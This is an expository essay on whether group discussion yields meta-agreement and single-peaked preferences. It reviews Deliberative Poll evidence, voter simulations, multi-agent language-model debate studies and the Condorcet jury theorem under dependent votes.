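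The theorem assumes that initial judgments alone determine the final ones, whereas people also exchange reasons and information. List accepts that a richer model might include these, but warns that adding them does not automatically avoid the result. A reason can itself be a proposition on the agenda, and the theorem then applies to judgments about that reason too.

The theorem is also a problem for the older hope of unanimity. If discussion must always end in complete agreement, and members' own initial judgments need not matter, the other four conditions allow only rules under which everybody adopts the views of the same fixed person. List remarks that this person is the equivalent of Arrow's dictator, although theorists had proposed consensus as a way to escape Arrow's theorem.

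List does describe a rule that would produce the structure meta-agreement is meant to produce. The group first finds the order of the options that fits the most members. Anyone whose ranking does not fit it then switches to the nearest ranking that does, changing their mind about as few pairs of options as possible. Suppose five people discuss the energy choice:

| Participants | Ranking before | Ranking after |
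|---|---|---|
| 2 | coal, gas, wind | coal, gas, wind |
| 2 | gas, wind, coal | gas, wind, coal |
| 1 | wind, coal, gas | wind, gas, coal |

Before the discussion, coal beats gas by three votes to two, gas beats wind by four to one, and wind beats coal by three to two. The order coal, gas, wind fits every participant's ranking except the fifth's, which fits once that participant reverses coal and gas. Gas then beats both coal and wind, so the cycle disappears. S rises from 0.8 to 1, but the index of substantive agreement stays the same because nobody's first choice has changed.

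List leaves to further research whether people's opinions actually change in this way. The rule also describes only the rankings, not why anyone revises them. The fifth participant may have learnt that gas is cleaner than coal, or may have given up a worry about imported gas because nobody else shared it.

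## Evidence from human deliberation and simulated voters

Most of the evidence on whether discussion brings people's rankings closer to a shared order comes from Deliberative Polls. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Those who come receive a balanced briefing in advance, talk in randomly assigned small groups, question panels of experts and policy makers, and answer the original questions again at the end. Moderators do not steer them towards or away from consensus.

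List and colleagues ran the first empirical test of whether discussion raises S, using nine of these polls with 132 to 343 participants each. Across the polls, participants had ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues. Six Texas electricity companies asked how they should meet demand, and three of them also asked about broader goals, such as low costs and a clean environment. An Australian poll asked who should be head of state, and a British one asked how the monarchy should change. A poll in New Haven, Connecticut, covered the future of the local airport and whether nearby towns should share property-tax revenue.

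### What changed over the weekend

S rose by 0.101 on average. List and colleagues expected smaller rises on salient issues, meaning those that had already received a lot of public attention, because people would have done much of their thinking before the poll. The results fit this expectation:

| Salience | Issues | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Six on electricity policies, one on revenue sharing | +0.141 |
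| Moderate | Three on electricity goals | +0.116 |
| High | Australian head of state, British monarchy, New Haven airport | −0.006 |

S rose by an average of 0.134 across the ten issues of low or moderate salience. The salient issues all had only three options, which leaves S less room to rise, but the pattern still holds on the scale that adjusts for the number of options.

The results behind the averages varied widely. On revenue sharing, S rose from 0.52 to 0.80. The options there ran from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing, so participants could easily see how to order them. On the British monarchy, S was 0.65 before and after, about the lowest possible value with three options. Even where S rose, some profiles remained far from single-peaked. In one Texas poll with five goals, the best order fitted 24% of participants before the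 discussion and 33% after it.

For ten of the issues, the questionnaires also tested factual knowledge, and List and colleagues divided the participants into two roughly equal groups by their final scores. On average, S rose by 0.147 among the better informed and by 0.052 among the rest, and it rose more among the better informed on all ten issues. On the salient issues, S rose by 0.081 among the better informed but fell by 0.106 among the rest, so the overall average hardly moved. The two groups began with almost the same average S, so the better informed did not start with more organised preferences, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their interest in politics.

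The rise in S does not seem to come from agreement on a favourite. The index of substantive agreement, A, is the sum of the squared shares of first choices. It fell by 0.046 on average and rose on only four of the thirteen issues. In the poll for the electricity company CPL, for example, 99 of the 146 participants who named a favourite at the start chose new wind or solar plants. Of the 206 who named one afterwards, 32 chose wind or solar, 96 chose energy conservation and 61 chose new fossil-fuel plants. A fell from 0.49 to 0.34, yet S rose from 0.39 to 0.52.

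### Doubts about the rise in S

S may also have risen in the CPL poll because sixty more participants named a favourite after the discussion than before it. List and colleagues define single-peaked rankings as having a most preferred option, but they calculate S as a share of the whole sample. S can therefore rise just because more people have made up their minds, which is a real benefit of discussion but is different from coming to share a dimension. If we assume that nobody without a favourite counted as fitting the order, and divide by the number who named one, the CPL figure falls from 58% before the discussion to 54% after it. The same calculation turns the rise into a fall in three other Texas polls on electricity policies, though the fall is very slight in the poll for Entergy. It also roughly halves the average rise over all thirteen issues, to 0.05. On revenue sharing, however, the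 share still rises from 57% to 82%.

The orders that fit best are not always easy to interpret either. In the poll for HL&P, another Texas company, the best order ran from fossil-fuel plants to renewable energy, then conservation, then buying electricity from elsewhere, which doesn't look like a trade-off between cost and the environment. About four-fifths of those who named a favourite at the end chose renewable energy or conservation. Anyone who ranks both of these above the other two options fits the order, whatever their ranking within each pair. S may therefore have risen because participants came to share a low opinion of fossil-fuel plants and buying electricity from elsewhere, which would be a kind of substantive agreement that A does not detect.

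Statistical tests of the rise in S are uncertain because researchers choose the order that best fits the data, so the sampling distribution of S is unknown. List and colleagues estimated standard errors as if the orders had been fixed in advance. Under that assumption, nine of the thirteen changes were statistically significant. But the best-fitting order changed on eight issues, so the values of S before and after discussion often refer to different orders. A change of order can even lower S, as it did among the less informed Australians, where S fell from 0.86 to 0.68 because many of them kept rankings that suited the old order.

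The polls also contained no paradox for discussion to remove. On all thirteen issues, some option beat or tied with every other option both before and after the weekend. Discussion changed the leading option on eight of them. The study supports the claim that discussion can make profiles more structured, but it doesn't show that discussion can break a cycle.

Few of the polls had anything like a control group. In the Australian poll, the participants' majority choice moved from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament, and the best order changed too. Neither changed among 227 people who gave the first interview but did not attend the weekend, or in a separate national sample of 3,439. This makes it unlikely that the news or the referendum campaign caused the shift, but the people who stayed away may have differed from those who attended.

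### The New Haven experiment

The New Haven poll provides a better test. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, randomly varied the order in which its sixteen small groups discussed the two topics. Eight groups discussed revenue sharing on Saturday morning and the airport in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone filled in the questionnaire after the first session as well as at the beginning and the end. S for revenue sharing changed as follows:

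| Groups | First interview | After the first session | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing first | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Airport first | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

In each half of the sample, S jumped during the period when its participants discussed revenue sharing. Both halves had received the same briefing and had the same chance to talk to friends and family beforehand, so neither the briefing nor those conversations can explain the difference between the halves after the first session. The later jump is harder to attribute, because that period also included a Sunday session in which everyone returned to both topics.

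The airport showed no such pattern. S rose by 0.01 among those who had just discussed it and by 0.06 among those who had not. The main local newspaper had published 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so most people had probably formed their views of the airport before the poll.

The New Haven result is the best evidence that the weekend itself can raise S, but it comes from one issue with unusually well-ordered options. It also does not separate the effect of talking from the effect of learning. Each session included questions to experts, and the share of correct answers about revenue sharing rose from 24% to 64% in the half that discussed it first and from 27% to 34% in the other half. Perhaps people who had studied the same facts on their own would have changed their rankings in the same way.

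### Whether the groups became more alike

A rise in S would be less welcome if it came from participants giving in to the majority or to the more confident speakers. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for such effects in 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each group's opinions on each issue before and after discussion, which gave 2,601 cases.

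They found slight homogenisation, meaning that opinions within a group became less spread out. This happened in 59.5% of cases, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average. In a group of twenty with a moderate spread of opinion, two people at opposite ends of the range could cause a slightly bigger fall by each moving 0.1 towards the average.

Groups were slightly more likely to become moderate than to polarise, with the average opinion moving towards the nearer end of the scale in 45.4% of cases. Luskin and colleagues also compared each group's movement with the initial views of its men, its better-educated members, its richer members, and those who were all three. On each comparison, the group moved towards the advantaged members' views in fewer than half the cases. Although these effects were small, the average participant moved by about 0.2 on the scale, so people did not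 ignore the discussion.

These findings probably depend on how the polls work. Participants do not have to reach a joint decision, moderators discourage shows of hands, and random assignment puts people with different views in the same group. Luskin and colleagues expect more conformity when a group seeks consensus or its members keep announcing their positions, but they did not test this by varying those conditions. Multi-agent debate normally meets at least the second condition, because the agents read one another's answers in every round, so we can't assume that it will resist conformity as the polls do.

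Robert Luskin and James Fishkin are among the authors of all three studies of Deliberative Polls, so replications by other researchers would be valuable.

### Simulated voters who move towards one another

Simulations can show which rules for changing one's mind would remove cycles, though not which rules people follow. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy simulate voters who hear one another's rankings but exchange no reasons. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, describes their procedure and repeats part of it with 51 voters and three options:

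1. Each voter starts with a ranking and a bias, b, between 0 and 1. A higher bias gives more weight to the voter's own view.
2. One voter, picked at random, announces a ranking.
3. Each listener considers the rankings between their own and the announced one. They adopt the ranking with the lowest cost, b × (distance from their own)² + (1 − b) × (distance from the announced one)².
4. Another voter speaks, and the round ends when everyone has spoken once.

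One way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn one into the other. Suppose a voter with the ranking c, b, a hears the reverse, a, b, c, which is three swaps away. If her bias is 0.8, she chooses the ranking that minimises 0.8 times the squared distance from her own ranking plus 0.2 times the squared distance from the announced one. Keeping her ranking gives 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Moving by one swap gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and moving further gives a higher total, so she moves by one swap. If the announced ranking were only two swaps away, keeping her own would give 0.8 and moving by one swap would give 1, so she would not move.

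With a moderate bias, such as 0.6, voters also move when they hear a ranking two swaps away from their own. The discussion can then settle only when all remaining rankings are within one swap of one another. With three options, this leaves at most two different rankings, which cannot produce a cycle. In Sahrani's simulations, no cycles remained when the bias was below about 0.73.

A stronger bias can create cycles. At a bias of 0.8, voters move only when they hear the exact reverse of their own ranking. A voter with c, b, a who hears a, b, c moves to either c, a, b or b, c, a. These two rankings and the speaker's are the three in Condorcet's example. Such moves can gradually eliminate the other three possible rankings, and the group then has a cycle unless more than half its members share one ranking. Sahrani found that exactly three rankings remained when the bias was between about 0.73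 and 0.85, and that some groups that had started without a cycle ended with one. Above that range, the bias keeps voters from moving at all.

The harmful range depends on how the model measures distance. With two other measures, Sahrani found that all six possible rankings survived in this range. Rad and Roy still report that strong bias generally tends to produce irrational group preferences. They also allow voters to be indifferent between options, and find that discussion tends to bring preferences closer to a form of single-peakedness that allows a flat peak. Both results hold whether or not the voters reach meta-agreement.

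Simulated voters with no idea of what the issue is can also produce a rise in S, so a rise alone doesn't show that people have come to see an issue in the same terms. But the model doesn't explain the Deliberative Polls very well. Cycles disappear among its moderately biased voters because those voters become nearly unanimous, whereas agreement on a favourite usually fell in the polls.

An earlier simulation, in *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model of preference aggregation* (2007), also links the removal of cycles to conformity. Its voters adjust their rankings to the majority among voters with similar rankings. Cycles become rarer only if voters listen to a wide enough range of others, and the resulting herding leaves fewer different rankings in the group.

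### Voters who also revise where the options stand

Sahrani objects that voters in Rad and Roy's model never consider the structure of the problem. In his own model, each voter has a level of support for each policy and an estimate of how much each candidate supports it. Voters rank candidates by how closely these estimates match their own policy views. This adds one step of the three-step account of meta-agreement, in which people agree on where the options stand. The model does not explain how people find the dimension, because the modeller supplies the list of policies.

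During the discussion, each voter replaces both sets of opinions with weighted averages of everyone's. The weights represent how much the voter trusts each person and stay the same throughout. This is a version of the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread.

In one of his examples, two voters fully support the first of two policies and completely reject the second. They differ only in what they think the candidates, a and b, support:

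| Estimated support for the two policies | Candidate a | Candidate b |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 before | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Voter 2 before | 1 and 0.9 | 1 and 0.1 |
| Voter 1 after one step | 0.85 and 0.63 | 0.85 and 0.37 |

Voter 1 initially prefers candidate a because she thinks a rejects the second policy, while voter 2 prefers b because voter 2 thinks b rejects it. Voter 1 then revises her estimates of the candidates' positions, giving 30% of the weight to her own estimates and 70% to voter 2's. After one step, she thinks b is less favourable to the second policy than a is, so she switches to b without changing her own policy views.

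Sahrani tested the model on data from America in One Room, a large event at which American voters discussed national policy before the 2020 election. He used the 247 participants with complete answers. The event's questionnaires did not ask for rankings, so he invented candidates, either by copying one participant's opinions or by averaging those of ten. He also added random errors so that voters' estimates of where the candidates stood would differ.

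In these simulations, S rose quickly and then levelled off, and cycles became less common. This is weak support for meta-agreement because the model averages policy views as well as estimates of the candidates. With the trust weights he used, repeated averaging eventually makes everyone's opinions identical, which would remove disagreement about how to rank the candidates even if voters had always agreed on the candidates' positions. A better test would hold the policy views fixed and let voters revise only their estimates.

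The model also predicted real changes of opinion poorly. Participants' scores before the event predicted their final scores better than the model did. For groups of participants with similar starting views, the model did reasonably well over the first few steps but then made them too much alike. On the environment and foreign policy, it predicted a conservative shift, but the participants became more liberal. Sahrani concludes that the model is a bad approximation of human deliberation and calls for a study that records people's rankings as well as their opinions before and after they talk.

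## Whether debate gives model agents' judgments the needed structure

Suppose ten agents rank three options before a debate and again after it. Before the debate, their majorities form a cycle: a beats b by seven votes to three, b beats c by seven to three, and c beats a by six to four. The debate could remove the cycle in two very different ways:

| | Before | After: organised disagreement | After: near-unanimity |
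|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ranking a, b, c | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Agents ranking b, c, a | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Agents ranking c, a, b | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents ranking c, b, a | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| S (largest share fitting one order) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| A (agreement on a favourite) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Majority result | cycle | b wins | a wins |

In the column for organised disagreement, three agents have swapped a and b in the lower part of their rankings. Every agent keeps its favourite, but none ranks b last any more, so every ranking fits the order a, b, c. Deliberative theorists hope for this pattern, and the human polls came fairly close to it, since S usually rose while A usually fell.

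In the near-unanimity column, five agents have changed their favourite. S is also 1, but only because hardly any disagreement is left, and the rankings don't show whether the five were persuaded or deferred to the largest group.

This test works better with ten agents than with three, because ten agents who ranked three options at random would reach an S of 1 only about 5% of the time, compared with 78% for three agents. A researcher would still need many debates, because agents change some of their answers when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between.

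No published study seems to have measured S before and after a debate among language models, or tested whether debate makes agents' yes/no judgments on connected claims more consistent as a set. Condorcet cycles do appear in research on training language models, but the voters there are people. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model, which scores a language model's replies during training, can represent the raters' majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle.

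### The nearest measurement

The closest evidence comes from *The Deliberative Deficit*, which applies the Deliberative Reason Index to groups of five agents. Political scientists developed the index for citizens' assemblies. Each agent rates typically 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a few policies. For every pair of agents, the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are. A group scores well if each pair disagrees about the policies to the same degree as about the statements.

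The index is close to meta-agreement in spirit, but it can't replace S. Suppose three agents have the rankings in Condorcet's example, and their views of what matters rotate in the same way:

| Agent | Policies, best first | Considerations, most important first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | cost, safety, fairness |
| 2 | b, c, a | safety, fairness, cost |
| 3 | c, a, b | fairness, cost, safety |

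Any two of these agents have a rank correlation of −0.5 on both the policies and the considerations. The group therefore gets a perfect score, just as five identical agents would, even though its majorities form a cycle.

Of the 1,980 runs, 660 were controls in which the agents answered the survey twice without discussing anything. Compared with these controls, discussion raised the index by about 0.029 when the prompt described good deliberation in some detail. With a shorter prompt, the gain was not reliably different from zero. In the twelve human assemblies, the index rose by 0.099 on average. The agents' largest gain, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, but discussion lowered the index on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

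The agents also disagreed much less than people did before discussion. The average distance between two agents' survey answers was about 6.5, compared with 18.8 between two people. Discussion brought the people closer together by 1.21 but moved the agents slightly further apart, by 0.26 to 0.37. The agents had started out close together, so they did not converge during these discussions.

A smaller experiment of 60 discussions gave the agents outlooks modelled on those of real participants. This raised their starting distance to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the policies. If this were meta-agreement, a shared view of what was at issue, their rankings should also have matched their considerations better than before. *The Deliberative Deficit* suggests that the agents were adjusting their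 considerations to suit the policies they already preferred. This reading is tentative, because it rests on three topics and two models.

The survey's design may have kept the changes small. The second questionnaire listed each agent's earlier ratings and rankings and asked it to update them, and there is other evidence that agents seldom move far from an answer they can see. A researcher could easily do better with the same materials, since the agents ranked the policies both times, which allows S and A to be calculated from their replies, and *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which introduced the experiment, released the simulation software.

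### Agents that change sides without hearing one another

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked whether agents change their opinions because of what other agents say. They gave six models the profiles of Korean citizens and posed policy questions with two possible positions, such as whether stronger penalties or voluntary efforts should come first in protecting the environment. Each debate had six agents, three on each side. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. The researchers asked each agent for its position before the debate and after every round, and kept those answers out of the conversation.

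Between 35 and 50% of the agents changed sides. On six of the seven questions the researchers could test this way, the even split became a clear majority. The agents replied to one another's points, and most gave reasons for both positions, so a reader of the transcripts would naturally assume they had persuaded one another.

Two controls suggest that most of the movement away from an even split comes from writing about the question, whether or not other agents take part. In the sealed monologue control, each agent wrote the same number of turns as in a debate but saw only its own. In five of the six models, the average final split was within half an agent per group of the split after a real debate. In the re-ask control, the agents answered the survey again without writing anything. About 16% of answers changed, but the groups stayed near an even split. Other agents had a smaller effect,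 about a third of an agent per group, mainly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start.

This result counts against both conformity and deliberation as explanations, because an agent in a sealed monologue has nobody to defer to. The private survey also makes it unlikely that agents were publicly stating the majority's answer while privately giving another. On six of the seven questions, groups that began entirely on one side ended close to groups that began entirely on the other. The agents seem to drift towards whatever position the model tends to reach after writing about the topic for a while.

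Such a drift could remove a Condorcet cycle. It could also produce organised disagreement, since a person can go through the three steps of meta-agreement alone, and perhaps a model can do something similar. In either case, the debate would not be the cause. The ten-agent test therefore needs a group that debates, a group that writes sealed monologues and a group that only answers twice. Jang and colleagues could not measure structure because they used two options, and a cycle requires at least three.

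They also compared their agents with a real deliberative poll. In 2017 a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 agents for each model from the records of people who had answered the first survey, and repeated the main stages:

| Share in favour of resuming, among those who took a side | Real panel | Agents, lowest to highest model |
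|---|---|---|
| First survey | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

The panel's views hardly changed during its three-day session, while the agents in all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. Sealed monologues again came within nine percentage points of the debates. All six models correctly reported the real outcome when asked directly, but giving the plant a fictional name brought none of them more than two points closer to the panel. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the real session included expert presentations and moderators, while each agent had only a few facts about the person it represented.

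Models can react strangely to information even without discussion. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five models the profiles of participants in America in One Room and a balanced policy briefing. The real participants' hostility to the opposing party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. Hostility rose by 0.50 among personas running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, fell five to seven times as much as in the real participants among those on three other models, and hardly changed among those on the fifth. When the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 among the personas on both GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison with the real participants is inexact because they also discussed the issues, but that difference can't explain why the personas became less hostile after reading articles unrelated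 to politics.

Personas may also lack the disagreement that a debate is meant to organise. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol's personas the original Korean survey questions, which asked for a first and second choice from a longer list. Two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same two options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way. A panel of personas may therefore have high S and A before the debate, and a researcher who measured them only afterwards could easily attribute them to the debate.

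### Agents that disagree without changing sides

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, found nearly the opposite. Groups of two or three agents debated 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some groups used a single model, and others combined models from one or several developers. At each turn, the agent received an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to test the other's position and avoid easy agreement, or no instruction about tone.

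These instructions greatly changed what the agents wrote. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies under the friendly instruction and in 10 to 19% under the hostile one. Yet their final answers to the survey questions matched their initial ones in 92.2 to 96.6% of comparisons. In another experiment, Qian privately told one agent to oppose whatever the other had just argued. The opposed agents changed their answers in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

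Agents that switched options had usually conceded a point. When agents reported strong agreement with an objection to their view, they changed their option in 55 to 100% of cases, though each type of group had no more than 20 such cases. Objections could also weaken an agent's support for its own reasons. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B usually kept its answer but lowered its rating of its earlier statement from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

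Debate could have organised the agents' disagreement even if their answers stayed stable. In the ten-agent example, no agent changes its favourite when this happens, and Qian recorded only favourites, not full rankings. Agents who had come to see a question in the same terms could therefore have produced the same figures as agents who had learnt nothing. A study that collected complete rankings could distinguish the two cases.

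The two studies may differ because of whether agents could see their own earlier answers. Qian's agents saw their initial answers at every turn. Jang and colleagues normally didn't remind agents of their starting positions. When they added one line that did, far fewer agents changed sides, and this held for every model. Having agents argue for their positions in an opening turn had about the same effect.

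Two other results fit this explanation. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to hold an average probability of 45.9% when it saw only the question, and 93.0% once its prompt included its own answer. Jang and colleagues also showed agents an argument against their current position and varied the label giving its source. When the label attributed the argument to the agent's own previous turn, 81 to 93% switched sides. Fewer agents switched when the label named another participant than when the argument had no label.

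This explanation is an inference, because no experiment has compared the two designs while changing only what the agents can see. The studies also used different models and questions. Jang's agents had personas and did not use extended reasoning, while Qian's had no assigned personas and reasoned before they replied. Repeating Qian's debates with the initial answers hidden would be a simple test.

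Agents sometimes change their answers during debate even when they can see their earlier ones. In Du and colleagues' experiments, agents could see their earlier solutions to arithmetic problems and still almost always converged. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards one must turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from the answer that a real participant had given before a group discussion. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points in the models' chat mode and 44 in their reasoning mode, and this consensus did not track accuracy. Agents may hold on to opinions more firmly than to answers to problems with a correct solution. If so, near-unanimity is the more likely outcome when agents solve puzzles,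 and an unresolved cycle is the more likely outcome when they rank policies.

### The same answer for different reasons

S and A describe the agents' rankings but not the reasons behind them. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) examines the reasons directly. It gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine, a drug that speeds up a dangerously slow heartbeat. One attributes the effect to stimulating a receptor in the heart, another to blocking a different receptor, and the third to inhibiting an enzyme. A count of answers would show perfect agreement, although at most one of these explanations can be right.

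The example is also a discursive dilemma. If the three agents voted on each explanation separately, each would lose by two votes to one, yet the agents would unanimously accept that one of the three is correct. Nobody would notice the contradiction if the program counted only the recommended drug.

Wang and Yang had three agents answer medical questions, read one another's reasoning once and answer again. They then took the agents who had voted for the most common answer and matched each step of one agent's reasoning with the closest step of another's. One program flagged contradictions between the matched steps, and another scored their similarity in meaning. With a version of Qwen from 2024, the results for questions where at least two agents agreed were:

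| | Contradictions before | Contradictions after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (four options) | 10.4% | 3.5% | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench (3 to 10 options) | 14.4% | 5.4% | 0.801 | 0.769 |

Debate thus removed most of the visible contradictions without making the agents' reasoning more alike. The agents seem to have dropped disputed steps instead of resolving them. In their reasoning on MedThink-Bench, agents who had debated covered fewer of the points in the experts' solutions than agents who had voted independently, a difference of 8.6 percentage points.

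Meta-agreement gives people a shared account of the issue but not a shared conclusion, whereas the medical agents share a conclusion but differ on what supports it. In the ten-agent example, nine agents could rank *a* first for nine incompatible reasons, and S would still be 1. Their majority would be consistent on that ranking but could be inconsistent on the next related question, where the differences in their reasoning might matter.

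The effect is fairly small and depends on the questions. The drop in the researchers' combined measure of alignment was negligible on MedQA and modest on MedThink-Bench. With Meta's Llama 3.3, the drop on MedThink-Bench was much larger, though on only 100 questions. The similarity scores also correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with the ratings of medically trained readers.

The fall in contradictions is less certain because Wang and Yang had to leave out questions on which no two agents gave the same answer. After debate, these made up 14 to 15% of the questions, up from 0.4% on MedQA and 5.6% on MedThink-Bench, so this debate sometimes increased disagreement. If every omitted question were counted as a complete contradiction, the debating agents would contradict one another more often than agents who never debated. That assumption is extreme, but the omitted questions were probably harder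 than the rest.

### What a protocol for meta-agreement would ask

The usual debate prompt asks agents to find the best answer. To aim at meta-agreement, a designer would first have to ask them what the options differ about, perhaps as follows:

1. Each agent privately ranks all the options and answers any connected yes/no questions. The program keeps these replies out of the conversation, since an agent that can see its ranking may just repeat it.
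2. Each agent proposes a dimension by naming two values that conflict in this case, such as low cost and clean air. The agents then discuss which proposal covers most of their disagreement.
3. The agents place the options on that dimension and argue about the facts behind each placement, without saying which option they prefer.
4. Each agent privately ranks the options again and names any concern that the dimension leaves out.

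The last request protects agents like the diner who enjoys both Bavarian and Japanese food but dislikes a mixture of the two. A prompt that demanded single-peaked rankings would produce an uninformative S of 1. When claims are connected, the agents would need to revise premises and conclusions together, as List concluded from his 2011 theorem.

Wang and Yang tested a protocol with some of these features. Each agent had to state a specific claim and name the medical fact that supported it. In the debate round, it also had to agree with, disagree with or extend a particular claim by another agent, and could disagree only by naming a fact against that claim. With this format, similarity on MedThink-Bench rose from 0.836 to 0.914 during the debate. Contradictions fell only slightly, from 13.7% to 12.7%, which suggests that the agents kept more of their differences explicit.

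The required format makes replies look somewhat alike, but removing its labels before scoring reduced the effect by only 6 to 10%. Compared with ordinary debate, accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower with Qwen and 6 points lower with Llama, though neither difference was statistically significant. The protocol also requires agents to give reasons for an answer but not to identify a dimension on which several answers could be placed, so it covers only part of the task.

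Asking agents to deliberate in a structured way may not be enough. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, agents given the longer prompt were asked to develop a shared understanding, engage with one another's arguments and avoid both premature consensus and averaging, yet they showed less than a third of the human gain. The four steps above are more specific, but nobody has tested them. We could credit the discussion itself only if S rose more than it does when agents go through the same steps without seeing one another's output, and A stayed roughly the same.

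## Discussion and the independence of votes

A group with consistent majority judgments can still be wrong. If a question has a correct answer, we also want the vote to produce it. Voting does this best when the voters make different mistakes, but discussion may lead them all to make the same one.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

Condorcet, who discovered majority cycles, also gave the standard argument that majorities tend to be right. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. For an odd number of voters, n, the majority is right with probability

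P(n) = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n voters, and each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. The theorem states that P(n) rises with n and approaches 1.

Suppose five voters are each right with probability 0.6:

| Voters who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² | 0.346 |
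| 4 | 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 0.6⁵ | 0.078 |
| At least 3 | | 0.683 |

If 25 voters choose independently between two answers, and each is correct with probability p = 0.6, the majority is correct with probability 0.846. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be correct. With more than two answers, p need not exceed one half. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that the probability that the answer with the most votes is correct approaches 1 as voters are added, if each voter is more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one. Their result suits multi-agent debates about multiple-choice questions.

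Now suppose that the five discuss the question and all vote alike. The group is then right only as often as their shared answer. If they all adopt one member's view, that is 60% of the time, and having five voters brings no benefit. If discussion raises this to 65%, every member is more accurate than before, but the group is less accurate than it would have been without discussion. Discussion that ends in unanimity makes the group more accurate only if the shared answer is right more than 68.3% of the time, or 84.6% in the group of 25.

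Siebe (2024), in *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation*, calls this pattern a "tragic rise in competence" and gives two models that produce it. Siebe concludes that we can't rank ways of discussing without knowing how the group will vote afterwards.

### Where dependence comes from

Voters can make the same mistakes without speaking to one another. Jurors who hear the same lying witness share misleading evidence, even if they vote by secret ballot. People who learnt the same methods may share blind spots even when they look at different evidence, and language models trained on much the same text may share misconceptions. Discussion also lets one voter's opinion directly influence another's.

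A standard model of influence, introduced by Philip Boland and colleagues in 1989, adds an opinion leader who does not vote. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Karge (2026) proves in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². It is π² rather than π because two votes are linked only when both voters copy the leader.

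If our five voters each copy the leader half the time, the correlation between any two votes is 0.25. When the leader is right, each voter is right 80% of the time and the majority is right 94% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right 30% of the time and the majority is right 16% of the time. Since the leader is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 63% of the time overall, down from 68% when the voters are independent. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, so a researcher who checked only individual accuracy would not notice the drop in the majority's accuracy.

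A much weaker influence is enough to make the theorem's conclusion about large groups fail. To overrule a mistaken leader, a large group needs each voter to be right more than half the time when the leader is wrong. That probability is 0.6 × (1 − π), which exceeds one half only if π is below 1/6. At π = 1/6, the correlation between votes is 1/36, or about 0.03. Above that correlation, a very large group is right no more often than its leader.

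### Independence given the problem and its evidence

Competent voters should agree more often than chance, so the word "independent" needs care. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, point out that if one juror votes "guilty", the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so a second competent juror is more likely to vote the same way. The usual remedy is to require only that votes be independent given the truth. Among guilty defendants, for example, knowing one juror's vote should not help predict another's.

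This remedy fails if the jurors share any other influence. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather makes every juror more lenient. Even among guilty defendants, an "innocent" vote then suggests that the sun is shining and that other jurors will be lenient too. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore hold fixed all the common causes of the votes, including the evidence and the circumstances in which the jurors consider it. The votes are then independent, provided that they do not affect one another.

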